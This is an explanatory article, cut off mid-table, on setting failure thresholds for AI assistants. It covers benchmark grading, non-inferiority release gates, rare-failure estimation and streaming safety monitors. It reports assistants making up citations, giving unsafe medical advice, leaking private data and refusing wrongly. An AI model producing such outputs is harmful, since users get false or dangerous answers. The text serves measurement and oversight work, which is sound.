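A team can give each failure type a severity weight and compare the weighted rates. If a privacy leak counts 20 times as much as a wrong fact, privacy leaks will move up the list. But multiplying every failure rate by ten also multiplies every weighted rate by ten, so the relative scores still don't change. The team can use the weights to decide what to look at first, but not to judge whether the total harm is tolerable.

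### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a widely used safety benchmark, shows what relative grading permits. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers, runs it. The official test gives a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazards, such as hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, some asking directly and others using simple tricks. A group of AI models then judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules.

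Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, give the formula behind the grades:

relative ratio = percentage of the system's responses that are violations / percentage for the reference system

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% violating responses |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
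| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit. The other four grades compare a system's violations with those of a reference. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two "accessible" models (those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights) that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and for each hazard. This guarantees that at least two accessible models earn "Good" or better, however many violations they produce. If every system, including the reference, produced ten times as many violations, the ratios would not change.

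The reference system's violation rates follow from the grade boundaries in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. "Poor" starts at three times the reference rate, so dividing that boundary by three gives the reference rate itself. These are the results for five of the twelve hazards:

| Hazard | Reference violation rate | Highest rate graded "Good" |
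|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.9% | 22.4% |
| Specialized advice (medical, legal, financial, electoral) | 18.5% | 27.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 24.4% | 36.6% |

Across all twelve hazards, the reference rate averages 18.7%, and "Good" extends to about 28%. A chatbot could give violating responses to 366 of the 1,000 prompts about indiscriminate weapons and still earn a "Good" for that hazard. The limit for weapons is more than twice as high as the limit for hate because the reference models did worse on the weapons prompts, not because anyone decided that helping to build a weapon matters less than making a hateful remark.

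These percentages overstate how dangerous the chatbots are in ordinary use. The prompts are designed to elicit bad responses, and few real users make such requests. Ghosh and colleagues also tuned the judging models to miss as few violations as possible, so the models wrongly mark many acceptable responses as violations.

That second problem is a good argument for relative grades. As Ghosh and colleagues point out, the same judges score the reference system, so much of their bias cancels out in the ratio. It doesn't cancel out for "Excellent", which allows less than 0.1% of responses to be violating, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. A flawless chatbot would miss that grade if the judges wrongly marked one acceptable response in 500 as violating.

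MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rated four of the 15 systems in its English results "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair", one "Poor" and none "Excellent".

In a trial version in Chinese, the reference system did so badly on nine hazards that a chatbot giving a violating response to every prompt would still be graded "Fair" on them. For indiscriminate weapons, one of the nine, MLCommons reports that "Good" extends to a violating rate of 89.5%, which implies a reference rate of about 60%. A "Poor" grade would require more than three times that rate, which is impossible because it exceeds 100%. Thirteen of the 15 anonymous systems MLCommons tested were "Good" or better overall, and none was "Poor". MLCommons describes this version as a work in progress.

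In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of the English safety test, with the same grading scale. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to improve over time, which would make each grade harder to earn. This could work well, but the pace depends on how quickly the makers of small open models improve them, not on anyone's judgment of how much risk is acceptable.

MLCommons warns that a good grade means a system is relatively safe, not free of risk, but its own wording has sometimes blurred the distinction. Its results pages describe "Good" as a "competitive" level of safety, while a 2025 FAQ from MLCommons called it the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art. Calling a level "acceptable" implies that somebody has judged the level itself, not just compared the system with others. The grades also get repeated without their reference rates. Stanford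 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists as a headline finding that several leading models received "Very Good" or "Good" safety ratings under standard use. Few readers would guess from those words how high a failure rate "Good" allows.

### When every assistant does badly

The clearest example from ordinary use is a 2025 study of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to four AI assistants in 14 languages. They judged about 3,000 answers on criteria that included accuracy, sourcing and whether the assistant separated fact from opinion. Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem:

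| Assistant | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% |
| Copilot | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 36% |
| Perplexity | 30% |

Gemini stands out on almost any relative measure. Its rate was twice the next highest, and the median method gives it a score of 7.6, above the usual cutoff of 3.5. (Its ordinary standard score is only 1.5, because that is the maximum for four values.) The median method would flag none of the others, even though nearly a third of the answers from Perplexity, the best of the four, had a significant problem. The scores would be identical if all four rates were a hundred times lower, with Perplexity at 0.3%.

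An earlier BBC study, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers from the same four assistants. The two studies used different questions and judges, so their figures don't measure a trend. Both tested products that their makers have since replaced, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

A broader benchmark of ten models found a similar pattern. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues simulated 48,540 conversations to test whether models support or undermine users' well-being. An AI judge scored the conversations, and in 83% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the judge. The models avoided undesirable behavior in only 53.1% of evaluations, and the best and worst models were 38.6 points apart.

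Those two figures set an upper limit on the best model's score. With ten equally weighted models, that score is highest if the other nine tie for last, in which case they would each score 49.2% and the best model would score 87.8%. So even the best model showed undesirable behavior in at least 12% of evaluations, and probably more, since nine models are unlikely to have tied. Ranking the models would show which one did best, but not how often it failed.

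### Levelling down

Comparisons between groups of users have a related problem, which philosophers call levelling down. This means making people equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods for making algorithms fairer do this, closing the gap between groups partly or wholly by reducing performance for the group that was doing better.

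Suppose a new version of the example assistant made up citations in 8% of conversations in every language, not only in Swahili. The gap would disappear, and so would the flag. Swahili speakers would be no better off, and everyone else would get about eleven times as many false citations. A team that aims to close the gap should check that it closed because the worse rate fell.

### Finding defects and certifying safety

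Relative flags are still useful, and people who rely on them can reasonably argue that they are meant for locating defects and that nobody should use them to certify that a system is safe. In the news study, for example, Gemini stood out mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. That is a specific weakness for engineers to investigate, and the other assistants' results show that it was avoidable. A fixed limit of, say, 5% would have flagged all four assistants without showing that Gemini's problem was unusual.

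This defense holds if someone separately checks whether the overall level is acceptable, and if everyone who reads the flags knows that an unflagged failure may still be serious. It is weaker when the cause is common to the whole system. Investigating individual wheels would not have helped Deming's wheel maker, because the production system caused the defects. Likewise, if a model gives poor medical advice in every language, engineers have no language in which it does well to compare with the others.

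The defense fails once people use relative results to make yes-or-no decisions. Ghosh and colleagues say that AILuminate's overall grade is meant to help nontechnical users with questions such as "Should I release this system?" A comparison with two small open models can't settle that question unless someone has already decided those models are safe enough.

A team can gradually make the same mistake in its weekly reviews. Suppose the example assistant's failure rates are ten times higher, and the team responds to its one flag by eliminating broken-format failures. No remaining failure type has a standard score above 2, so nothing is flagged. The assistant still produces about 730,000 failures a week, including 80,000 cases of unsafe medical advice.

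## Setting an absolute threshold

An absolute threshold can catch uniformly high failure rates that relative thresholds miss, but someone has to choose it. One way is to decide how much harm to tolerate, then calculate the failure rate that would cause that much harm.

### From tolerated harm to a limit

Many failures do no harm. A user who gets unsafe medical advice may ignore it or check with a pharmacist first. Expected harm therefore depends on three numbers:

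expected harms per week = failure rate × interactions per week × chance that a failure causes harm

Solving for the failure rate gives the limit:

limit = tolerated harms per week / (interactions per week × chance that a failure causes harm)

Suppose the example assistant's team will tolerate an average of one injury a week from unsafe medical advice, and estimates that one unsafe answer in 1,000 injures someone. With one million conversations a week, the highest acceptable rate of unsafe answers is 1 / (1,000,000 × 0.001), or 0.1%. The assistant's actual rate of 0.8% implies about eight injuries a week.

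*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses a similar calculation in the other direction, estimating expected harm by multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the prevalence of such failures in real use and by their severity. Benchmarks report only the failure rate, so prevalence and severity have to come from usage data and expert judgment.

For illustration, suppose the team also sets a limit of 0.1% for privacy leaks and 2% for the other six types:

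| Failure type | Failure rate | Limit | Rate ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 1.0% | 2% | 0.5 |
| Ignored instruction | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Wrong refusal | 0.9% | 2% | 0.45 |
| Made-up citation | 1.1% | 2% | 0.55 |
| Privacy leak | 1.0% | 0.1% | **10** |
| Rude tone | 1.3% | 2% | 0.65 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 0.8% | 0.1% | **8** |
| Broken format | 3.0% | 2% | **1.5** |

Three types exceed their limits, and two of them, privacy leaks and unsafe medical advice, didn't stand out when compared with the other types. Sampling noise doesn't change any of these results. The low end of the 95% confidence interval for broken format is 2.3%, and the high end for rude tone is 1.9%. If every rate were ten times higher, all eight types would exceed their limits.

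The limit is only as accurate as the numbers used to calculate it. If traffic doubled, the limit for unsafe medical advice would halve to 0.05%. The chance that an unsafe answer causes harm is usually the least reliable estimate. The limit would be 0.01% if one unsafe answer in 100 caused an injury, but 1% if only one in 10,000 did, and the assistant would already meet that higher limit.

Separate limits also stop a team from offsetting severe failures with fewer minor ones. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, gives each class of failure its own probability and distinguishes harms that have a price from those that don't. Under this approach, the system must stay within the limit for a severe harm, however useful the system is otherwise.

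### How much testing a limit needs

The team needed only 2,000 conversations to show that the assistant exceeds its limit for unsafe medical advice, but it would need more to show that a repaired version meets the limit. A repaired version with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still have a 13.5% chance of giving no unsafe advice in another 2,000 conversations.

The highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test follows from a short calculation:

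1. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 2,000 clean conversations, the upper bound is 0.15%, which is too high, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) puts the exact requirement at just over 2,995. A 1% limit needs only 299 clean trials, while a limit of one in 10,000 needs almost 30,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result on it could only establish an upper bound of 0.14%.

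A looser limit needs far fewer tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, set a 20% tolerance in advance for wrongly admitting a component. It found no such errors in 20 components, which put the exact upper bound on the error rate at 13.9%, so the result passed. The paper claims only that the error rate is below that bound, not that the evaluator never makes mistakes.

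A clean test of 3,000 conversations is also hard on good systems. A version with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through without a failure only 22% of the time. The team can allow a few failures if it runs a larger test:

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed to establish 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

With the largest of these tests, the same version would pass 57% of the time. The team must choose the test size beforehand, because the 95% guarantee no longer holds if it keeps adding conversations after each failure until the result looks acceptable.

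### Related prompts and repeated answers

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but testers often write many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction for this, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation within groups

With groups of 25 similar prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 prompts then provide only as much information as about 880 independent ones, so a test with no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.34%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the correlation for the final figure.

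A model can also answer the same prompt safely one time and unsafely the next, which complicates setting a threshold. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model had no failures in three attempts, and a small group produced most of the failures. A prompt that fails a fifth of the time still has a 51% chance of getting three safe answers, so three attempts can easily miss it.

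Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, therefore sampled many more answers. The main experiment used 90 prompts from 18 risk categories and collected 100 answers to each from four models, with randomness turned down as far as possible. Multiplying each failure rate by 100,000 gave the expected number of failures in that many answers. For two of the models, the result depended heavily on what counted as a failure:

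| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| All of these and gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

GPT-OSS would meet a 2% limit under the first two definitions, but its failure rate under the third is almost four times that limit. A team therefore needs to define a failure when it sets the limit. The models are older and the prompts are deliberately risky, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use of current assistants.

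Broadwater's calculation treats every answer as independent, which the paper describes as a practical approximation that may understate the uncertainty. Collecting 9,000 answers by repeating 90 prompts gives a better estimate of how often each of those prompts fails, but it doesn't test any additional prompts.

### Failure budgets and error budgets

Some teams take limits from a published scale instead of calculating their own. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a failure budget for each of four risk classes:

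| Risk class | Example | Weighted failures allowed per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | Credit decisions, medical triage | 1 |
| Customer-facing | Customer service chatbot | 5 |
| Internal productivity | Document summaries | 20 |
| Experimental | Research prototypes | 100 |

A critical failure counts as 3, a high-severity one as 2, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. If the example assistant were customer-facing, its budget would be 5. Unsafe medical advice, counted as critical, would use 24 by itself (8 failures per 1,000, multiplied by 3). Broken format, counted as low severity, would use another 15.

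The weights account for severity, but they also let a drop in one failure offset a rise in another, which *RADE* rules out. If the team eliminated broken format, unsafe medical advice could rise from 0.8% to 1.3% without changing the weighted total.

Bajaj's numbers also need checking before anyone adopts them. In one example, a credit system has five weighted failures in 100,000 requests. That is 0.05 per 1,000, or 5% of its budget, but the paper's table shows 50% and labels the system "WARNING", a status that starts at 80% under the paper's rules. Bajaj also says the strictest budget is consistent with the Basel requirements for banks' risk models, but cites the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act instead.

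Software operations teams use a simple absolute threshold called an error budget. A service-level objective is a target for how well a service performs, such as the share of requests it handles successfully, and the error budget is the amount of failure the target allows. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* describes a service with a 99.9% objective and one million requests in four weeks, which gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. Under the policy, the budget determines when engineers should turn from new features to stability.

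An objective can look absolute but still come from a baseline. Google's *Example SLO Document* bases its availability objective on four weeks of measurements, rounded down to the nearest 1%. It says nobody had yet checked whether the numbers matched users' experience. If the example team did the same with unsafe medical advice, it would round its measured rate of 0.8% up to a 1% limit and accept ten injuries a week. The limit would then stay fixed, but it would be based on what the assistant already did rather than on how much harm is tolerable.

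Teams also commonly base a threshold on the performance of the people or process that the AI system replaces. Suppose nurses on a telephone line give unsafe advice in 0.3% of calls, and the team makes that the assistant's limit. This threshold is relative, because it would change if the nurses improved. It also ignores volume. At that rate, nurses who take 10,000 calls a week would give unsafe advice 30 times a week, while an assistant would do so 3,000 times in a million conversations.

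### Criteria from rail safety

Railways have spent decades on the same problem, and their criteria mix both kinds of threshold:

| Criterion | Rule | Kind of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one | Relative |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Keep reducing risk until the next safety measure would cost too much for the risk it removes | Partly relative |
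| Minimum endogenous mortality | A system may add only a small amount to the lowest natural death rate | Absolute once someone fixes the number |
| Harmonised design targets | Certain technical failure rates must stay below set limits | Absolute |

GAMAB uses existing systems as the baseline, so it would permit a high level of risk if those systems were dangerous. According to *Common safety method guidance* from ORR, the British rail regulator, European rules are similarly meant to maintain safety levels and improve them where reasonably practicable.

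*Railway industry guidance on managing risks* (2017) explains that the ALARP test considers how much a particular measure would change collective risk. Global Railway Review describes the method as a cost-benefit analysis. For the example assistant, ALARP would require a cheap fix for unsafe medical advice even if the rate were already below 0.1%. It might not require an expensive fix with little benefit, so ALARP alone doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk is tolerable.

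The minimum endogenous mortality method starts from the death rate from natural causes in the age group where it is lowest, older children and young teenagers. The traditional figure is two deaths per 10,000 people a year. Engineers assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, so they divide this rate by 20 to get a limit for each system of one death per 100,000 people a year. The calculation begins with a baseline, but the limit doesn't depend on how safe any railway is.

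Rail engineers also divide a limit among the parts of a system. The standard *EN 50126-2* (2017) includes methods for deriving a system's safety requirements and apportioning them to subsystems. The example team would need to divide its limit too if it tolerated one injury a week from the entire assistant. If it gave half of that allowance to unsafe medical advice, the limit for that failure would fall to 0.05%.

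### Monitors with a chosen error rate

A team can also set a limit on the errors of a monitor, a program that checks the assistant's answers and raises an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, studied monitors that score an answer while the model is still writing it. An alarm goes off the first time the score falls below a cutoff. Their method chooses the cutoff as follows:

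1. Collect answers from the same kind of use as the monitor will face, and label each one safe or unsafe.
2. For each possible cutoff, count how many safe answers would set off an alarm.
3. Choose the highest cutoff for which (false alarms + 1) / (safe answers + 1) is no more than the chosen level.

With 1,000 safe answers and a chosen level of 5%, the cutoff may cause at most 49 false alarms. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average over possible sets of labelled answers. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound in the third step to keep the rate within 5% for, say, 95% of possible sets. Both versions assume that the labelled answers and the later ones come from the same distribution, which may not hold if new kinds of users or attacks appear.

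In tests on mathematics problems, both versions kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits and caught wrong solutions about halfway through. More complex monitors caught more of the wrong solutions, but later. Detection also depended heavily on the scoring model. With a scorer trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful answers, but on another data set, with a general safety model called Llama Guard as the scorer, they caught less than 80%.

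These guarantees limit false alarms, not the assistant's own failure rate. The method can limit missed failures instead. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the example assistant's monitor would interrupt about 49,600 conversations a week that contained no unsafe medical advice. If it caught 80% of the unsafe answers before users read them, 0.16% of conversations would still contain one, which is above the 0.1% limit. The monitor would have to catch at least 87.5% to meet that limit.

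### Failure types that testing has not found

All the limits so far apply to types of failure the team knows about. To estimate the chance of meeting a new type, statisticians often use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 30 types of failure each occurred exactly once in 3,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation would reveal a new type is about 1%.

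A team that checks this estimate after every test and stops when it looks low enough may stop on a lucky streak. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the team checks. The method works like a series of bets. To test whether the chance of a new failure type is below 10%, the team tracks an imaginary gambler's money, which grows a little after each session without a new type and shrinks after each session with one. If the chance were 10% or more, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. Once the money has grown that much, the team can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

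The method requires tests drawn independently from the expected real use, or from a different mix whose relation to real use the team knows. It also requires a reliable way to recognise failures and decide which are new. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories. With accurate labels, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the bound below 10%. Using a cheaper AI judge and checking only some of its labels reduced the number of trusted labels needed to 896, but increased the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

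A 10% bound is not very reassuring for a large service. For the example assistant, it would allow up to 100,000 conversations a week with a type of failure nobody had seen in testing. The bound also doesn't account for severity, and the paper points out that no amount of sampling can limit expected harm if an extremely rare failure could do unlimited damage.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good's approach beyond situations a team has never tested to those it has tested too few times. This could show a team where to test next, even when it has seen every type of situation at least once.

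### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

One objection to absolute thresholds is that the numbers are arbitrary, since it is hard to justify a limit of one injury a week rather than two. *Is it safe enough?* (2017), a paper on railway risk, calls drafting valid acceptance criteria "a daunting task". The problems with Bajaj's budgets also show how easily a number can look better supported than it is.

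How much harm to tolerate is a value judgment that no calculation can settle. A team that refuses to choose a number and leaves the example assistant as it is still accepts about eight injuries a week. The formula separates the value judgment from the factual estimates, so if someone thinks the chance of injury is one in 100, the team can investigate past cases to find out.

Who chooses the limit also matters. Google's *Implementing SLOs* says that everyone with a stake in the organization should approve an objective, that the people responsible for meeting it should agree it is achievable, and that there should be a process for refining it. These conditions are sensible but leave out the users who could get hurt, so limits for serious harms also need outside scrutiny.

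A team can also justify its choice of confidence level, usually 95%, by the consequences. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A test with no failures would then have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. If the test has to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, that takes 9,204 clean trials, about three times as many as the 95% rule requires.

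### Hard tests and ordinary use

A failure rate depends on how hard the test is, so a team could meet a limit by asking easier questions. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from acceptance tests. Tests that look for faults should favour hard and suspicious cases, while acceptance tests should resemble real use because their purpose is to estimate how often the system will fail.

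Zhao illustrates the difference with an old study of IBM software, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that caused a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Results from hard tests are still useful if the team weights them by how common each kind of request is:

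overall failure rate = sum of (share of real use × failure rate) over all kinds of request

If health questions make up a tenth of the example assistant's conversations and account for all its unsafe medical advice, a failure rate of 8% on those questions means 0.8% overall. An overall limit of 0.1% then corresponds to 1% of health conversations. Testers can show that the assistant meets it with 300 health conversations that contain no failures, instead of 3,000 general ones.

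This works only if the team knows how common each kind of real use is and the test questions of each kind resemble real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The prompts may be closer to real attacks, but there is little public data on those. Finding no failures on such prompts sets no limit on failures in real use unless something else links the two.

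Zhao also argues that reliability differs between users of the same system. Someone who asks about drug doses every day is more exposed to unsafe medical advice than someone who only wants recipes. An average over all users may be right for calculating total harm, but it doesn't describe the risk to either person.

### Harms too rare to count

The example team tolerates one injury per million conversations. Testing for injuries directly would take about three million conversations without an injury, even if the team could find out what happened to every user. Testing the limit on unsafe answers takes only 3,000 conversations without an unsafe answer, because unsafe answers are more common than injuries. But the conclusion then depends on the team's estimate that one in 1,000 unsafe answers leads to injury.

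Some failures are too rare for testing to show whether their rate has fallen. Kaur calculates that if a team can run at most 100,000 tests and the original failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, seeing no failures can't provide even modest evidence that the rate has halved. The team then needs another kind of evidence. For catastrophic harms, developers often set thresholds based on what a model can do rather than how often it fails.

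Another option is to make the failure more common and work backwards. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did this with models that extra training had taught to write more secure code. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure how the extra training changed the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, then reverse that change and exaggerate it until insecure code becomes common.
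2. Use unlabelled answers to find a level of exaggeration at which failures are common but the failure rate hasn't started to level off.
3. Label about 1,000 answers at that level. Use the failures to estimate how quickly the rate falls as the exaggeration decreases, and extrapolate to the real model.

The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line:

estimated rate = exaggerated rate × e^(−slope × distance to the real model)

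In one example, 124 of 1,024 exaggerated answers were insecure, while 2,000 answers from the real model typically contained no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates, some for rates of only a few in 100,000, against direct counts from much larger samples. Thirty-seven were within a factor of three. Among the longer programs, the worst estimate was about eight times too low.

So a team can estimate a rare failure without measuring it directly, but it should leave a wide margin between such an estimate and its limit. The method also requires access to the model's word probabilities before and after the training. The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code and may not carry over to long conversations about medicine.

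### Slices that exceed the limit

The example assistant's overall rate of made-up citations is well within the 2% limit, even though its rate in Swahili is four times the limit.

AI failures on medical questions can be concentrated in a few of them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions. Without reference material, the models made high-risk errors 12.0% of the time on average. But several questions had high-risk error rates above 60%, even when averaged over six ways of using the models, most of which supplied reference material. On the worst question, all 34 models were wrong and 33 made a high-risk error.

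The remedy is to apply the limit to important slices as well as to the whole. With a 2% limit for each language, Swahili would clearly fail, because even the low end of its confidence interval is 4.1%. More slices require more tests, but the number is manageable for loose limits. Showing that a language meets a 2% limit takes about 150 conversations without a failure, or 3,000 for 20 languages. A 0.1% limit would take 60,000 for the same 20 languages, so a team may have to test separately only the slices where a failure would do the most harm.

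## Release tests that compare a new version with the old one

An update is often ready before a team has agreed on an absolute limit for every type of failure, but the team can still check whether it is worse than the version people already use. A release gate is a test or condition that can block a release. A regression gate blocks a new version's release when its results are worse than the old version's, so it is a relative threshold with the old version as the baseline.

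Assay is a tool that automatically tests AI software when developers change it. Its design record, *ADR-005 v2*, argues for comparing each new version with the old one because absolute thresholds such as 0.85 "create adoption friction" and are hard to justify across teams and fields. According to the record, people usually want to know whether a change made things worse, which is a separate question from whether the result is good enough. Two teams may disagree about whether 0.85 is acceptable, but both would want to know if a score had fallen from 0.92 to 0.85.

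Assay's gate would block that change if the maximum drop were set to 0.05. The gate applies only to numeric scores, so a yes-or-no check, such as whether an answer follows the required format, has no baseline. Comparing failure rates fairly takes a few more steps, because each rate summarizes thousands of yes-or-no results.

### How a regression gate works

Suppose the example assistant's team has a new version and wants to know whether it gives more wrong facts than the old one, which did so in 1.0% of conversations. The team first chooses a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new version may be and still pass. The term comes from drug trials. The team sets the margin at 0.5 percentage points and then does the following:

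1. Fix the conversations, the grading method and the settings before seeing any results.
2. Run both versions on the same 2,000 conversations, and grade all the answers in the same way.
3. Sort the conversations by which version failed.
4. Calculate the difference between the failure rates and the highest difference that is still plausible.
5. Release the new version if that upper bound is below the margin. Otherwise, block it.

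Here are some possible results:

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version succeeds** | 1,966 | 14 |
| **Old version fails** | 8 | 12 |

The old version failed 20 times and the new one 26 times, or 1.3%. Only the 22 conversations in which one version failed and the other succeeded affect the comparison:

difference = (14 − 8) / 2,000 = 0.3 points

standard error ≈ √(14 + 8) / 2,000 = 0.23 points

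95% upper bound = 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.23 = 0.69 points

The measured difference is within the margin, but the upper bound exceeds it, so the gate blocks the release. If the same proportions held in 8,000 conversations, the upper bound would be 0.49 points and the new version would pass.

An ordinary significance test would lead to the opposite decision. A difference of 0.3 points is only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so a team that blocks only statistically significant regressions would release this version. That rule also gives teams a reason to run small tests, because they are less likely to find a significant regression with fewer conversations. A non-inferiority test is harder to pass with fewer conversations, because the team needs evidence that the new version is not much worse.

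Using the same conversations for both versions makes the comparison more precise. With two separate samples of 2,000, the standard error would be 0.34 points, and the team would need about twice as many conversations to match the precision of using the same ones.

Even so, a strict gate can block good versions. If the new version were exactly as good as the old one, and the two disagreed as often as in the table, the new version would have about a 69% chance of passing with 2,000 conversations. With eight independent gates like this, one for each failure type, its chance of passing them all would be about 5%. With 8,000 conversations for each gate, that chance would rise to about 97%.

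Using the same margin for every failure also ignores severity. A margin of 0.5 points would let unsafe medical advice rise from 0.8% to 1.3%, and expected injuries from eight a week to 13. The team could reduce the margin to 0.1 points for this failure, but halving a margin quadruples the number of conversations needed. To give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 2,700 conversations with the wider margin and about 68,000 with the narrower one. If all the unsafe advice occurs in the tenth of conversations about health, testing only those would reduce the 68,000 to about 6,800.

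### Comparing versions without correct answers

A regression gate still needs someone to decide which answers are failures. Chen, Ma and colleagues, researchers at Australia's national science agency, proposed a way to compare systems without doing this in *MARIA* (2025). They list four reasons why correct answers may be unavailable: nobody can know them, they emerge only years later, they cost too much to establish, or an organization chooses not to collect them. Their method estimates the new system's marginal risk:

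marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the old system

Nobody can measure either risk directly, so a team uses substitutes. It can check whether each system gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded, compare the systems' abilities and speed, or have them compete in games such as trying to persuade each other. Chen and colleagues would call one system better overall only if it did at least as well on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. If each system does better on some dimension, they treat the two as incomparable.

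In their case study, two people at an organization score each application from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if the scores are too far apart. The organization wanted to replace one of the first two with a language model. The researchers had the model score each application ten times and also tried paraphrased versions. The model was fairly consistent, but it agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and its scores may have favored large vendors. The study covers only the first two of the method's four phases and gives no figures for these findings.

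Consistency is a poor measure of safety, since a model that recommends the same dangerous dose every time is perfectly consistent. The method also assumes that the risk from the existing human process is tolerable. If it isn't, a finding of no added risk is little evidence that the model is safe.

Chen and colleagues recommend saving scarce expert checks for critical or high-risk cases when evaluators disagree. This part of their approach fits easily into a regression gate, where the example team could have doctors read only the medical conversations in which the two versions gave materially different advice. Bad advice that both versions give doesn't affect the difference between their failure rates, so the doctors would learn which version was worse, but not how often both were wrong.

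### How an update can remove a flag

Comparing versions can also correct a misleading result from flags that depend on how a failure's rate compares with the system's other failure rates. In the assistant's original results, broken format had a rate of 3.0% and a standard score of 2.4. Suppose an update leaves that rate unchanged but doubles the other seven. The mean rises from 1.29% to 2.2%, and the standard score for broken format falls to 1.8, so the rule that flags scores above 2 now flags nothing. Using medians doesn't help, because the median-based score falls from 8.8 to 2.0, below its cutoff of 3.5.

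A report that counts flags would show one problem in the old version and none in the new one, even though the expected number of failures had risen from 103,000 a week to 176,000. A comparison with the old version would show that broken format hadn't regressed but the other seven types had risen by 0.8 to 1.3 points, well beyond a margin of 0.5.

Before closing a flag that has disappeared, a team should therefore check that the failure's own rate has fallen. A failure whose rate hasn't changed can also gain a flag because other failures have become less common.

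### How small regressions add up

After each release, the new version usually becomes the baseline for the next one. Suppose each update raises the rate of wrong facts by 0.5 points, and the gate allows increases up to and including that amount. Leaving out sampling noise, this is what happens:

| Release | Rate of wrong facts | Change from the latest version | Change from the original version |
|---|---|---|---|
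| Original | 1.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5% | +0.5, passes | +0.5, passes |
| 2 | 2.0% | +0.5, passes | +1.0, blocked |
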